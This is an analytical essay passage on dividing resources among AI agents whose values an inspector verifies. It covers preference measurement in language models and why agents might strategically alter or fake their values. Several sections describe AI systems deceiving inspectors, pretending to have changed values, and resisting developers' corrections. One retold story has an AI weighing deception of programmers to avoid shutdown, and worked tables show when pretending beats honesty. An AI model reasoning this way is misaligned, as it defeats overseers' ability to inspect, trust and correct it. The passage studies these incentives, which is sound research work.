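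Ceppi and colleagues call a false type *harmless* if an agent could never gain by passing as it, whatever the others report. Under the Nash rule, B, which values X at 70, can't gain by claiming anything between 50 and 70, whatever A claims, so those lies are harmless. B can gain by claiming more than 70 if A claims still more, or less than 50 if A claims still less, so the inspector has to catch only those lies. (B's defence of claiming 51 worked by influencing what a dishonest A would claim, and A has no such choice if it is inspected too.) A, which values both regions equally, has no harmless lies, because every false claim would benefit it against some opponent. How precise an inspection has to be therefore depends on the agent's values as well as on the rule.

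Inspections can also be rare if the same agents meet repeatedly. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) consider a planner who gives one indivisible resource to one of several agents in every round, without payments. The planner can audit the winner to learn how much it valued the resource. The audit comes too late to take the resource back, but the planner can treat the agent less favourably in later rounds. Their rule keeps the total loss of welfare below a fixed bound however many rounds there are. The expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it. The approach still works if the audits are noisy or if agents can distort them to some extent.

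When lying is easy and the inspection is weak, a divider may do better not to follow the measurements exactly. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study agents that compete for scarce items and can inflate the signals of how much they deserve them, though exaggerating more takes more effort or resources. In one case with two agents and one item, the best rule gives the item to the agent with the higher signal unless both are in a middle range, where a lottery favours the stronger agent without guaranteeing that it wins. Agents in the middle range then have no reason to inflate their signals, and the strongest agents don't have to exaggerate as much to stay ahead. The drawback is that the item sometimes goes to the less deserving agent. Li and Qiu's agents all want the same thing, unlike A and B, but a divider of regions could similarly avoid rules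 that turn small differences in measured values into large differences in shares.

A divider can also ask for more evidence. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) credits Deneckere and Severinov (2022) with showing that when each agent has to send several signals, a rule can come close to full efficiency even if faking takes little effort. An inspector of AI agents might likewise measure the same valuation in many ways, so that an agent would have to fake all the results consistently.

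### Four things an inspection might certify

The Italian agency examined finished papers, whose quality the researchers could no longer change. But an agent or its owner may be able to alter the preferences that an inspector examines, so it matters exactly what the inspection certifies.

| Question about the agent | Evidence an inspector would need |
|---|---|
| What does it value now? | Its choices, or a reading of the program that produces them |
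| How long has it valued this? | Earlier measurements, or dated copies of the agent |
| Why did it come to value this? | Records of its training, and of who changed it and for what purpose |
| Will it go on valuing this? | Limits on later changes, or repeated inspections |

Four agents might all value X at 60 and Y at 40 today. The first has had these values since it was first trained. The second acquired them last week, when its owner retrained it for a different job. The third changed its own values to get a better share, and the fourth did the same but plans to change back once it has its share. An inspection of their current values would correctly give the same result for all four, and the Nash rule would then treat them identically.

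The inspector would need to know the agents' history to distinguish the one with long-held values from the other three. Knowing when the values changed wouldn't distinguish the agent that its owner retrained from the two that changed for strategic reasons, since the values of all three might be a week old. The inspector would also need evidence of why they changed. Even a complete account of the past might not show which agent will change back.

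The standard models address only what an agent values now. In Kephart and Conitzer's model, the agent starts with a type and then chooses which signal to send. Dai and colleagues allow an agent to value the resource differently in each round but assume the underlying probabilities never change. In both cases, the type is fixed before the agent makes any choice, and the only danger is that the agent will pass as another type.

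Kephart says that the model covers students who learn how best to guess on an exam, but not students who learn algebra, because algebra improves the ability the exam is supposed to measure. A real value change is like learning algebra. It may be a costly way to pass as another type, but the agent has actually become that type.

### How far AI preferences can be inspected today

Researchers currently infer what a language model values mostly from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked in both orders, to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option, and then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their method treats the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability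 that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. If one set of utilities predicts the choices well, the model's preferences are coherent enough to rank the outcomes on a single scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models fit better. They also report structures inside the models that represent these utilities, so an inspector might eventually be able to check them without relying on choices alone.

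A divider would need points that express how many times as much one region is worth to the agent as another, which a ranking doesn't provide. These ratios have no meaning unless the scale has a zero, so the inspector would have to include an outcome in which the agent receives nothing and measure every other outcome from there.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, set such a zero and tested whether the ratios stay the same across contexts. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but the ratios changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio in one context was 2.47 times as large as in another.

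A change of that size would greatly affect a division. An agent that valued X and Y equally in one context would value them at about 71 and 29 in another, which is further apart than A and B are in the running example. The divider could rank the regions correctly and still give the agent the wrong share. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether the models' preferences change with the context or the models are guessing what each kind of reader expects. If they are guessing, the inspection does not measure what the models value.

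Context matters more than wording. In a separate test of how one model ranked countries, Trhlik and colleagues found significant differences in 37 percent of comparisons between contexts, but in only 10 percent when they rephrased the question. Framing also affects some models more than others. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested how often 30 models chose a long-term option over a short-term one under eight descriptions of the situation. The rate shifted by more than 20 percentage points for some models and barely changed for others.

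An inspector might get better evidence by watching what models do instead of asking what they prefer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their decisions with uncertain outcomes, and found that these estimates described the models' actions much better than their stated preferences did. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' stated principles with their choices in specific scenarios. These scenarios were hypothetical, however, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model has to face the consequences of its choice.

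Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to choose shorter versions more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues also found. This is encouraging for a future inspector, although the most capable model in the tests by Trhlik and colleagues was also the most sensitive to context.

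Even consistent choices may be weak evidence of what a model will work for. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and predicted about 94 percent of the choices held out from the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2 percent of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

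The models could do better work, since urging them to make an effort produced the preferred version 76.8 percent of the time. The promised outcomes also affected their work, which got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. One explanation is that the fitted utilities describe how a model answers questions about outcomes, not what it tries to bring about. Another is that models don't adjust their effort to rewards the way people do. A divider can use the measured values in either case, but if the first explanation is right, a share that matches them may be worth little to the agent.

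Any inspection that relies on behaviour is also less trustworthy if a model suspects it is being tested and chooses differently as a result.

Researchers know much less about where a model's preferences come from. Wang and colleagues found several that training doesn't easily explain. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoid it. The models also dislike tasks from the real estate industry, for no obvious reason. An inspector who can't explain an ordinary preference would struggle to show that a model had acquired a preference for strategic reasons, unless there was a record of the change.

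Researchers can, however, change preferences deliberately and measure the result. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to bring its political preferences closer to those of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, describe a similar result with games that economists use to study people. OpenAI's GPT-4o played games about cooperation, trust and the division of money. The researchers used its choices to estimate how much it disliked being better off than the other player. Their estimate was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people.

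They then trained copies of the model on a few hundred examples of how an agent with different preferences would play. One set came from an agent that cared only about its own payoff, and another from an agent that also considered what would happen if everyone acted as it did. When the researchers estimated the preferences again, each copy's preferences had moved towards those of the agent it was trained to resemble. Prompting the model to behave like these agents had much less effect.

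Chen, Hansen and Lu propose that independent evaluators use such games to certify AI systems before deployment. A certificate would apply to a particular version of a model with particular instructions, tools and tasks, and it would expire or require a new test if any of these changed. This would partly address whether an agent will keep its current values, because later retraining would void the certificate. But an agent that changed its values the day before the test would still receive a valid certificate for its new ones.

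## Why an agent might change its values before it is inspected

Most theorists of AI expect an agent to avoid changing its values, because a later version of itself with different values would not work for what it wants now. The case for strategic value change, such as rewriting preferences the day before an inspection, rests on an exception to this view when other agents can see an agent's values and respond to them.

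### The presumption that agents protect their goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He expects almost all advanced AI systems to guard against changes to their utility functions, which describe everything they want. In a 2009 talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them. The agent then works against its old goal for the rest of its existence. An agent could do itself the same damage by making a small mistake when rewriting its goals, so he expects agents to study themselves closely before they modify anything.

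Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity. It covers only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, since any sensible agent changes its subgoals when it learns something new. Bostrom considers it in a sense more fundamental than the drive to survive. A software agent that can copy itself may not care whether a particular copy keeps running, but it still has reason to want some agent to keep pursuing its goals.

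Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. At every step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world, a, and the utility function it will have at the next step, u′. It then observes something, e, and the cycle repeats. In simplified form, an agent whose present utility function is u rates each pair of choices by

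Q(a, u′) = E[u(a, e) + γV(u′)].

E is the average over what the agent might observe, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. V(u′) is the value of the rest of the future, measured by u, if the agent acts on u′ from then on. Measured by u, acting on u does at least as well as acting on anything else, so V(u′) cannot exceed V(u), and the agent gains nothing by changing its goals. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only into versions that act equally well by its original values.

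The theorem applies to agents that Everitt and colleagues call *realistic*, which foresee the effects of a change and judge those effects by their present values. An agent that ignores the effects is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident. A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever values it will have then, so it has a strong reason to change them. In one of their examples, a chess program finds a bug that lets it install a utility function that always gives the maximum score, even when the program loses.

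A hedonistic agent and a realistic one would make opposite changes in the running example. A hedonistic A would put all 100 of its points on Y. It would still receive Y, but would now value it at 100 instead of 50. This would not manipulate the division, and B would lose nothing. A realistic A that wanted part of B's region would manipulate the division by moving its points towards X, for the same reason that a liar would claim to care more about X.

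Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the old goal by the time it fails to act on it. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic responds with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and chooses something that will prevent it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a more moderate doubt from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving them, but not guaranteed to do so.

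Marian's critic seems right about any agent that cares now about what happens later, and an agent that bargains over resources for future use must care about that. In any case, these doubts only weaken the reasons for keeping one's values, without giving a reason to change them.

### What changes when others can see the goals

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues relies on the assumption that an agent's actions in the world can affect what it observes, but its choice of utility function cannot. They describe this as mainly a technical assumption, and it is reasonable if nobody else can look inside the agent. It fails in a verification-based division because A's share of X and Y is part of what A observes, and if an inspector reads A's values before the division, that share depends on u′. A can then gain more by changing its values than it loses through worse behaviour later.

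In the talk, Omohundro had already listed three circumstances in which an agent might change its utility function. Two are unusual: the utility function might refer to its own contents, or it might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts saves resources. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent might give itself a real desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal this to a potential attacker. If the attacker believes the desire is real, it doesn't attack, and the agent never has to take revenge.

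Bostrom gives a similar list, which includes two exceptions that involve other agents. First, an agent may lose valuable deals because its partners don't trust it to keep its word. It could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. Second, others may simply prefer that an agent have certain goals, and the agent can then change its goals to satisfy or frustrate them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also makes an exception for situations in which other agents' actions depend on the agent's goals.

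Economists applied the idea to people much earlier. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts from people who blush when they lie. Blushing is embarrassing when it exposes a lie, but people who are known to blush can benefit greatly in dealings that require trust. Frank's model explains tastes by their usefulness in such dealings, where people must commit to doing things they will later not want to do.

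The argument for strategic value change has four premises:

1. Other agents treat an agent according to its values.
2. They can see those values.
3. The agent can alter its values.
4. By its present values, the agent does better by altering them than by keeping them.

If all four premises are true, an agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its present values will change those values. A divider who allocates resources by verified values makes two of the premises true. The division rule makes other agents' treatment of the agent depend on its values, and the inspection makes those values visible.

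In the running example, A would get the same larger share by really changing to 66.7 for X as it did by lying. A gains from this by its old values, provided the changed A still uses the share as the old A would have. This is consistent with the reasoning behind goal preservation, because in both cases the agent asks which values would best serve what it wants now. The answer changes when someone else inspects its values.

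### Why the agent can't simply behave differently

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, work out the argument in most detail. They give three conditions that probably account for most cases in which an advanced AI would want to change its utility function:

- It expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
- It cares how other agents will interact with it.
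- Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

They think the expected improvement is probably necessary and sufficient by itself, but that an agent will rarely expect one unless the other two conditions hold. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in its surroundings would have no reason to change its values, because how others treated it would not matter. An AI that faced a few agents of comparable power would probably make some changes.

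It seems impossible at first that an agent could expect to do better by its old utility function, U, after adopting a new one, U′. Suppose π is the best behaviour under U and π′ is the best under U′. If the agent does better by U after the change, then π′ must be better than π by the standard of U, which contradicts the assumption that π was the best. If π′ really is better, the agent could adopt it and keep U.

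Miller and colleagues describe a villain who holds a gun to an agent's head and has a neuroscanner that can read the agent's utility function, U. The villain will shoot the agent and then destroy everything it values unless it changes what it wants. Changing only its behaviour won't satisfy the villain, because the scanner would show that U is the same. The agent is able to change U, and the best plan as judged by U includes doing so.

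Let W(b, v) be the worth, by the agent's present values V, of the outcome when it behaves in way b and others see values v in it. If others respond only to behaviour, v makes no difference, so the agent can keep V and choose the best b, and no change of values could improve on that. If others respond to the values themselves, an agent that keeps V can reach only outcomes worth W(b, V) for some b. Some W(b′, V′) may be higher than all of these, so changing its values to V′ could lead to a better outcome by its present values.

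A report is a kind of behaviour, which is why A has no need to change its values in the report-based regime.

Bostrom mentions a case in which nobody inspects the agent's values. Some agents treat their own decisions as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will decide. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal towards the others because that would be evidence that they are doing the same. But Bostrom notes that it could get an equivalent outcome by acting in each instance *as if* it had the altruistic goal, since the outcome depends on its choices rather than the values behind them.

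Promises fall in between, because they concern behaviour that hasn't happened yet. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI promises Alice a reward for being nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AI has nothing to gain from paying. Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to be nice. The AI would be better off if it visibly made itself hate breaking its word. A reputation for honesty might also help, but Miller and colleagues think it would matter less for agents that can rewrite themselves. An agent that had just broken a promise could repair the damage by changing its values, so it would have less to fear from losing its reputation.

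An agent may change its values to provoke a hostile response that serves its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies. It visibly changes itself so that green paperclips cause it great harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, producing the paperclips the original AI wanted.

### Splitting 100 dollars

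Miller and colleagues also apply the argument to bargaining. Two agents have to split $100, and if they can't agree, both get nothing. Suppose one of them changes its utility function so that it suffers enormously unless it gets at least $80. The other agent can see this and knows that a lower offer would fail, so it will probably accept $20 rather than get nothing.

In this example, the agent's suffering has to come from *agreeing* to less than $80, so that it truly prefers no deal to a bad one. If it suffered just as much from getting nothing as from getting $50, it would have no reason to turn down $50, and the other agent could call its bluff. An agent that changes its values in this way gives up the ability to settle, which makes its demand credible.

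When two such agents meet, their demands add up to $160. Each would rather have no deal than accept less than $80, so both get nothing. Assuming two ordinary agents would split the money equally, an agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other agent is ordinary | The other agent insists on $80 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays ordinary | $50 | $20 |
| The agent insists on $80 | $80 | $0 |

An agent does better by changing its values if the other agent is ordinary, but not if the other has already changed. Once one agent has changed and proved it, the other gets $20 if it stays the same and nothing if it changes too. Each agent therefore has reason to change early, before it knows what the other will do.

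If the agents have to choose without that knowledge, the better choice depends on p, the proportion of agents that insist on $80. Insisting earns 80(1 − p) on average, while staying ordinary earns 50(1 − p) + 20p, or 50 − 30p. The two are equal when p is 0.6. If fewer than 60 percent insist, another agent gains by becoming insistent, and if more do, it gains by staying ordinary. At 60 percent, both kinds earn $32 on average, compared with $50 if nobody had changed, because 36 percent of meetings end with nothing for anyone. Miller and colleagues describe a similar balance between aggressive and passive agents, in which neither kind drives out the other.

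Lying can also end in no deal. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, considers agents that can claim to prefer no deal to some possible outcomes. An agent that knows everyone's preferences can make the Nash rule select any single outcome that both sides really prefer to no deal, by claiming to find all the others unacceptable. If both agents do this, they usually end up with no deal. Given a second chance, two agents that lied could still tell the truth and split the money, while two agents whose values had really changed would refuse.

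Agents with points can't reach quite such a bad result. No share is worth less than zero points, so no agent has a reason to refuse one. But both can still lose by their *old* values. If A really came to value X at 66.7 points and B at 51, each would get mostly the wrong region, just as if both had lied.

### A convincing pretence would be better still

Miller and colleagues add that an agent would prefer to fake the change. An agent that has really changed will sometimes act against its old values. One that convinced others it had changed when it hadn't would get the same treatment and keep its old values.

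Their paper opens with a story in which an AI that wants only paperclips faces this choice. Its programmers are thinking of turning it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would realise that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. It then considers pretending to care about them, but decides that they would probably find out. So it actually changes its values, giving its programmers' desires the same weight as paperclips. Later it rewrites its code to make its goals easier to read, so that the programmers can check them. By its original values, successful deception would have been the best plan, but the real change was the best one it could carry out.

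What the agent does therefore depends on how well others can observe its values. Suppose that agent A earns 50 points if it is honest. If it pretends to have different values, it earns 62.5 if the pretence works and nothing if the inspector catches it. If it really changes its values, it earns 60, as measured by its old values.

| Chance of catching a pretence | Pretending | Changing | Neither | A's best choice |
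|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5 | 60 | 50 | Pretend |
| 2% | 61.3 | 60 | 50 | Pretend |
| 10% | 56.3 | 60 | 50 | Change |
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 50 | Change |

With these numbers, A switches from pretending to changing once the inspector catches more than 4 percent of pretences. Improving the inspection further makes no difference to A, because A has already stopped pretending. The 60 is only an assumption. If a real change earned less than 50, a good inspection would make honesty A's best option.

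An agent could also try to combine the two by changing its values and arranging to change them back later. Miller and colleagues point out that once the agent has its new values, it has the usual reasons to preserve them and won't want to change back. The reversal has to happen against its will, for example through a hidden program that restores the old values after a certain time. The changed agent may suspect that its former self planted such a mechanism and spend resources looking for it. Other agents may suspect it too, which makes them less willing to reward the change.

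Others can learn what an agent values without a formal inspection. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could show one another their code, or agree to run a program that reads everyone's code and reveals only the utility functions. An agent's ordinary actions also reveal some of what it wants, and to hide this it would have to act against its own interests. Refusing to reveal anything may not help either, because if every agent with something good to show agrees to an inspection, others will assume the worst about those that refuse.

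Evidence on current language models suggests that pretending to have different values would often be enough. Trhlik and colleagues found that models' measured values shift a lot with context, so an inspector could hardly tell a model that had changed its values from one that answered differently during the test. The pressure to make real changes will probably grow as inspections improve.

### Whether agents can edit their values and prove it

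The argument assumes that the agent can alter its own values. Miller and colleagues mostly take this for granted, but an AI agent may have no access to its own program, or may not understand it well enough to make a precise change. It might also change its values successfully but be unable to convince anyone that it had.

A doesn't always need to change its values precisely. By its old values, A does no worse than before as long as its new valuation of X stays below B's 70. If the new valuation goes above 70, A loses all of Y and ends up worse off. An agent that can't control its changes well should therefore aim for a smaller one. Aiming for 60 would leave A a margin of ten points, and A would still get 58.3 if its valuation landed exactly there. A also needs to know roughly what B values, just as it would if it were lying.

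*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a version of the problem that requires less of the agents. DiGiovanni wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Before they bargain, each can make commitments that limit how it will bargain later, and DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values as commitments. Each can also open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend the time thinking and developing new abilities. They then tell each other what they demand and what they will do if talks fail. If Alice has committed to getting at least 50 percent and Bob to at least 70, talks fail and they do what they said they would, which may mean walking away or fighting.

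Agents in the model need not be able to edit themselves finely or verify each other's source code, and their abilities can change over time. An agent might instead hand over its remaining decisions to a successor with different values, or have its values changed by further training. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside an AI system, might then let others verify the result. But the model assumes that agents make only commitments that are fully credible to the agents that matter. It therefore shows how agents might bargain using crude changes of values, and leaves open whether they could prove those changes.

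Agents with finer control over their values could prevent some of the damage. DiGiovanni's agents can make conditional commitments, such as demanding everything from an opponent that would give in and otherwise fighting for no less than half. An agent in the $100 example could insist on $80 only against agents that would accept $20, and settle for $50 with others like itself. It would have to build this condition into its values and show the other side the whole arrangement. An agent that can make only crude changes has to insist on $80 against everyone or no one.

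One side can also remove the other's reason to change by refusing to learn about the change. If Alice visibly refuses to learn what Bob has committed to, his commitment can't influence her, so he has less to gain from making it. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because Bob might do the same. A divider in the verification-based regime can't use this defence, since it has promised to look at everyone's values.

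### Agents that want to stay as they are

An agent that could win a larger share by changing its values might still refuse, because it wants to keep them for their own sake. Bostrom lists preferences about one's own goals as a reason for changing them, as when an agent wants to become more compassionate, but such preferences can also be a reason to keep them. If A would mind losing its old values as much as losing 15 points, no change is worth making, since even the best one gains it less than 14.3 points.

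Whether AI agents will have such preferences is an open question. In a discussion of Southan, Ward and Semler's paper, one participant compares AI agents to Gandhi, who would resist becoming someone willing to murder, and thinks that current AI systems seem to care about things similarly. One of the paper's authors replies that an AI might hold its goals less deeply, and that instrumental reasoning alone wouldn't make it protect them. But Gandhi might object to becoming a murderer without objecting to a change that prevented murders. An agent that cares about outcomes in the world will accept a change to its values that improves those outcomes, however deeply it cares. It would resist every change only if it also cared about *being* an agent with its current values.

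Competition could eliminate agents that resist changing their values. Miller and colleagues consider an environment in which many AIs need the same limited resources, all have the same technology, and even a slightly less successful one dies. Each AI devotes a fraction p of its utility function to influencing others and the rest to its original goals, and a higher p brings in more resources. Without an agreement to limit p, they expect p to approach 1, because AIs with a higher p would outcompete the others. The survivors would want almost nothing except what helps them survive. Agents that divide a resource only once, or that can live on an equal share, face far less pressure to change.

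A series of changes can also leave an agent opposed to the values it started with. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, one AI wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks, and they form an alliance by giving both goals equal weight. A powerful third AI then threatens war unless they come to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. They agree because, by their shared values, the many extra thumbtacks make up for a world without paperclips. The first AI now hates what it originally wanted, although it judged each change an improvement at the time. It could have protected itself by accepting, along with its first change, a rule against any later change that made things worse by its original values. But its allies would then have had less reason to trust its new values.

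### When developers choose the values

Developers, rather than the systems themselves, set the values of current AI systems through training. DiGiovanni's model leaves out developers' strategic choices, though some cases it covers would involve them. For example, AIs might bargain over the model spec (the document that sets out how a model should behave) of a jointly trained successor. Or a model spec that others can audit might commit an AI to bargaining impartially.

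A developer that benefits from its agent's share has an incentive to change the agent's values. In the $100 example, the developer could train an agent to refuse anything less than $80 and send it to negotiate. The agent returns with $80, which the developer spends according to its own unchanged values. This is a form of *strategic delegation*, in which someone sends a representative whose preferences differ from their own to get a better outcome. The developer can do this whatever the agent thinks of the change, so an agent's unwillingness to alter its own values prevents it only if the agent can resist the developer.

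A model might try to resist its developers' changes to its values. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will oppose changes to its utility function, even when its designers want to correct a mistake. But developers have far more control over training than a model does, and experiments that shifted a model's political or economic preferences show that developers can already make such changes, at least roughly. They can also measure the result and retrain until the values are what they want, which reduces the risk of overshooting.

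The rest of the argument still holds if we replace the agent's present values with the developer's interests. Two developers can still ruin each other's prospects by each sending an agent that insists on $80. And even if an inspector established that an agent had never modified itself, the developer could have made a strategic change to its values during training.

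## What a real change of values costs and whose values count the gain

The comparison between pretending and changing assumed that A earned 60 points from a real change. The running example shows what that figure depends on. Suppose A really comes to value X at 66.7 and Y at 33.3, and an accurate inspection finds those values. The Nash rule then gives A all of Y and a quarter of X, the same share A got earlier by lying. By A's old values, this share is worth 62.5, compared with 50 if A hadn't changed.

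A gets the full 62.5 only if the changed A uses the share as the old A would have. Let k be the *retained fraction*, the fraction of the share's worth that remains, by A's old values, after the changed A decides how to use it. The change is then worth 62.5k, which is more than 50 only if k is above 0.8. If more than a fifth of the share's worth goes to things the old A didn't care about, A would have been better off not changing.

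### When the old aims survive the change

Suppose A wants to build telescopes, and X and Y are equally good sites for them. A might acquire a liking for X that has no effect on what it builds. After the division, A still puts telescopes on all the land it receives, so k is 1.

A might instead come to value X more because it now wants something that X is better for. If X has richer soil and A has learned to love gardens as well as telescopes, A will prefer X, but it will also plant gardens. If the gardens displace 30 percent of the telescopes, the retained fraction k is 0.7 and the change is worth 43.75, which is less than A had to begin with. k can even be negative. In the example by Miller and colleagues, the paperclip maker ended up hating paperclips and would use any resources it won to get rid of them.

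An agent that wants to manipulate a division should therefore look for the narrowest change that will move its valuation. It is unclear whether AI systems can change themselves this narrowly. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model's political preferences, the effect carried over to new situations, which suggests that a trained preference may spread further than an agent would like. But they wanted the effect to spread, and they did not try to change a preference between resources without changing the model's aims.

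Even a plain liking for X can leave A much worse off by its old values if agents can trade after the division. The changed A values half of X as much as all of Y, so it would accept slightly more than half of X in exchange for Y. It would then hold about three quarters of X, worth 37.5 by its old values, and k would fall to 0.6. B wouldn't offer this trade, because half of X is worth 35 to B and Y only 30, but someone who had bought land from B might.

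The retained fraction that A needs also depends on how far it moves.

| A's new valuation of X | Worth of its share by its old values | Retained fraction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51.0 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 54.5 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 58.3 | 0.86 |
| 66.7 | 62.5 | 0.80 |
| just under 70 | 64.3 | 0.78 |

Large changes leave more room for loss, but they probably also disturb an agent's aims more. Suppose every point that A moves towards X reduces the value of its share by 1 percent. A then does best by moving to about 61, which is worth 52.5, so most of the possible gain is lost. At 2 percent per point, A should not change at all, because its first point of movement would gain it about one point of value and lose it the same amount, 2 percent of the 50 it already has.

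A real change also lasts, while a liar can choose a new lie for each division. Suppose A later divides two similar regions with a third agent, C, that values X at 60 and Y at 40. With its old values, A would get Y, worth 50. The changed A cares more about X than C does, so it gets five sixths of X, worth 41.7 by its old values. Measured by those values, A loses 8.3 of the 12.5 points it gained against B, and a second such division leaves it worse off overall.

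### Why a real change gains no more than a lie

Let V be A's old valuation, V′ its new one, and f(V′) the share it gets when the divider applies the rule to V′. A lie is worth V(f(V′)) to A. A real change to the same valuation is worth kV(f(V′)). Since k is at most 1,

kV(f(V′)) ≤ V(f(V′)).

If the change benefits A, the left side is greater than V(f(V)), which is what A gets by keeping its old values, so the right side must be greater too. This means that for every real change that benefits A in the verification-based regime, there is a lie that would benefit A at least as much in the report-based regime. The reverse isn't true. With k at 0.7, A's lie still gives it 62.5, but the corresponding change gives it 43.75.

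Bei and colleagues proved that no lie can more than double an agent's utility under the Nash rule, for any number of agents and any valuations. A real change of values therefore cannot benefit an agent that retains half or less of the share's worth.

Under a strategyproof rule, V(f(V)) is at least V(f(V′)) for every V′, and therefore at least kV(f(V′)), so an agent can't gain by lying about its values or by really changing them. Equal slices and the wasteful rule by Cole and colleagues are both strategyproof. But a divider inspects agents mainly so that it can use rules that liars could otherwise exploit, like Nash's, and an agent can gain from a real change only under such rules.

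The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The other agents' valuations are fixed, and nobody responds to A's change.
- The divider uses the same rule in both regimes, and the rule considers only what agents value now, not how they came to value it.
- Lying is free in the report-based regime, and A can claim any valuation that it could adopt. If passing as another type has a cost, as in the framework of Kephart and Conitzer, a change might pay where the lie doesn't.
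- By A's old values, the changed A uses its share no better than the old A would have.
- A doesn't care about having particular values for their own sake.

The fourth assumption is usually safe, because the old A could have used the share in any way the changed A does. It can fail if the change brings other benefits, for example if neighbours trust the changed A more and help it build. The first assumption is the most likely to fail. In the $100 example, a real change of values can win the agent $80 when a mere claim to have changed might not be believed.

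*Implementation of Efficient Investments in Mechanism Design* (Tomoeda, 2016) describes a close parallel. Before the resources are allocated, an agent pays a third party, which returns some or all of the money depending on the outcome. If the third party returns more when the agent wins a certain licence, for instance, the agent has a real reason to bid more for that licence and behaves like an agent of another type. Tomoeda calls a rule *commitment-proof* if no agent can gain from such a contract.

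Commitment-proofness is weaker than strategyproofness, because an agent could get the same allocation by lying about its type, without leaving any money with the third party. A contract can therefore benefit the agent only if the lie would too. Money that the third party keeps has the same effect as a retained fraction below 1. The parallel isn't exact, because Tomoeda's agents can pay one another and the contract doesn't change what they ultimately want.

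### A manipulated division that passes the fairness tests

After the inspection, the divider can check whether its division is fair. The table shows what each share is worth to each agent under both sets of A's values.

| | By A's new values | By A's old values | By B's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share: Y and a quarter of X | 50 | 62.5 | 47.5 |
| B's share: three quarters of X | 50 | 37.5 | 52.5 |

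The division is proportional and envy-free by the values the inspector found, as the Nash rule's divisions always are. A's new values are real, so a second inspection would confirm the result. But A's change left B with 52.5 points instead of 70.

A divider that recovered A's old values and repeated the tests would also find nothing wrong. A would have 62.5 points and B 52.5, and neither would envy the other. No swap could help both of them, since A already holds all of Y. The division is also one of the outcomes Sobel found when agents lie. These tests set a minimum for each agent, and B is still above it. B can complain only that the Nash rule would have produced a different division if A hadn't changed.

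If an agent changes its values too much, a division can be fair by its new values but not by its old ones. If A had raised its value for X to 75, it would have received 71 percent of X. That share is worth 53.6 by A's new values, and the division is again envy-free. By A's old values the share is worth 35.7, and A would much prefer B's share.

Even if the divider knows exactly what A did, it could still defend the division by appealing to what the agent that now exists wants. If it gave this agent only Y, as the old values imply, the agent would get a third of what it wants while B got 70 percent of what B wants. Every agent's values have a cause, and a rule that discounted recent values would also penalise an agent whose owner had retrained it for a different job.

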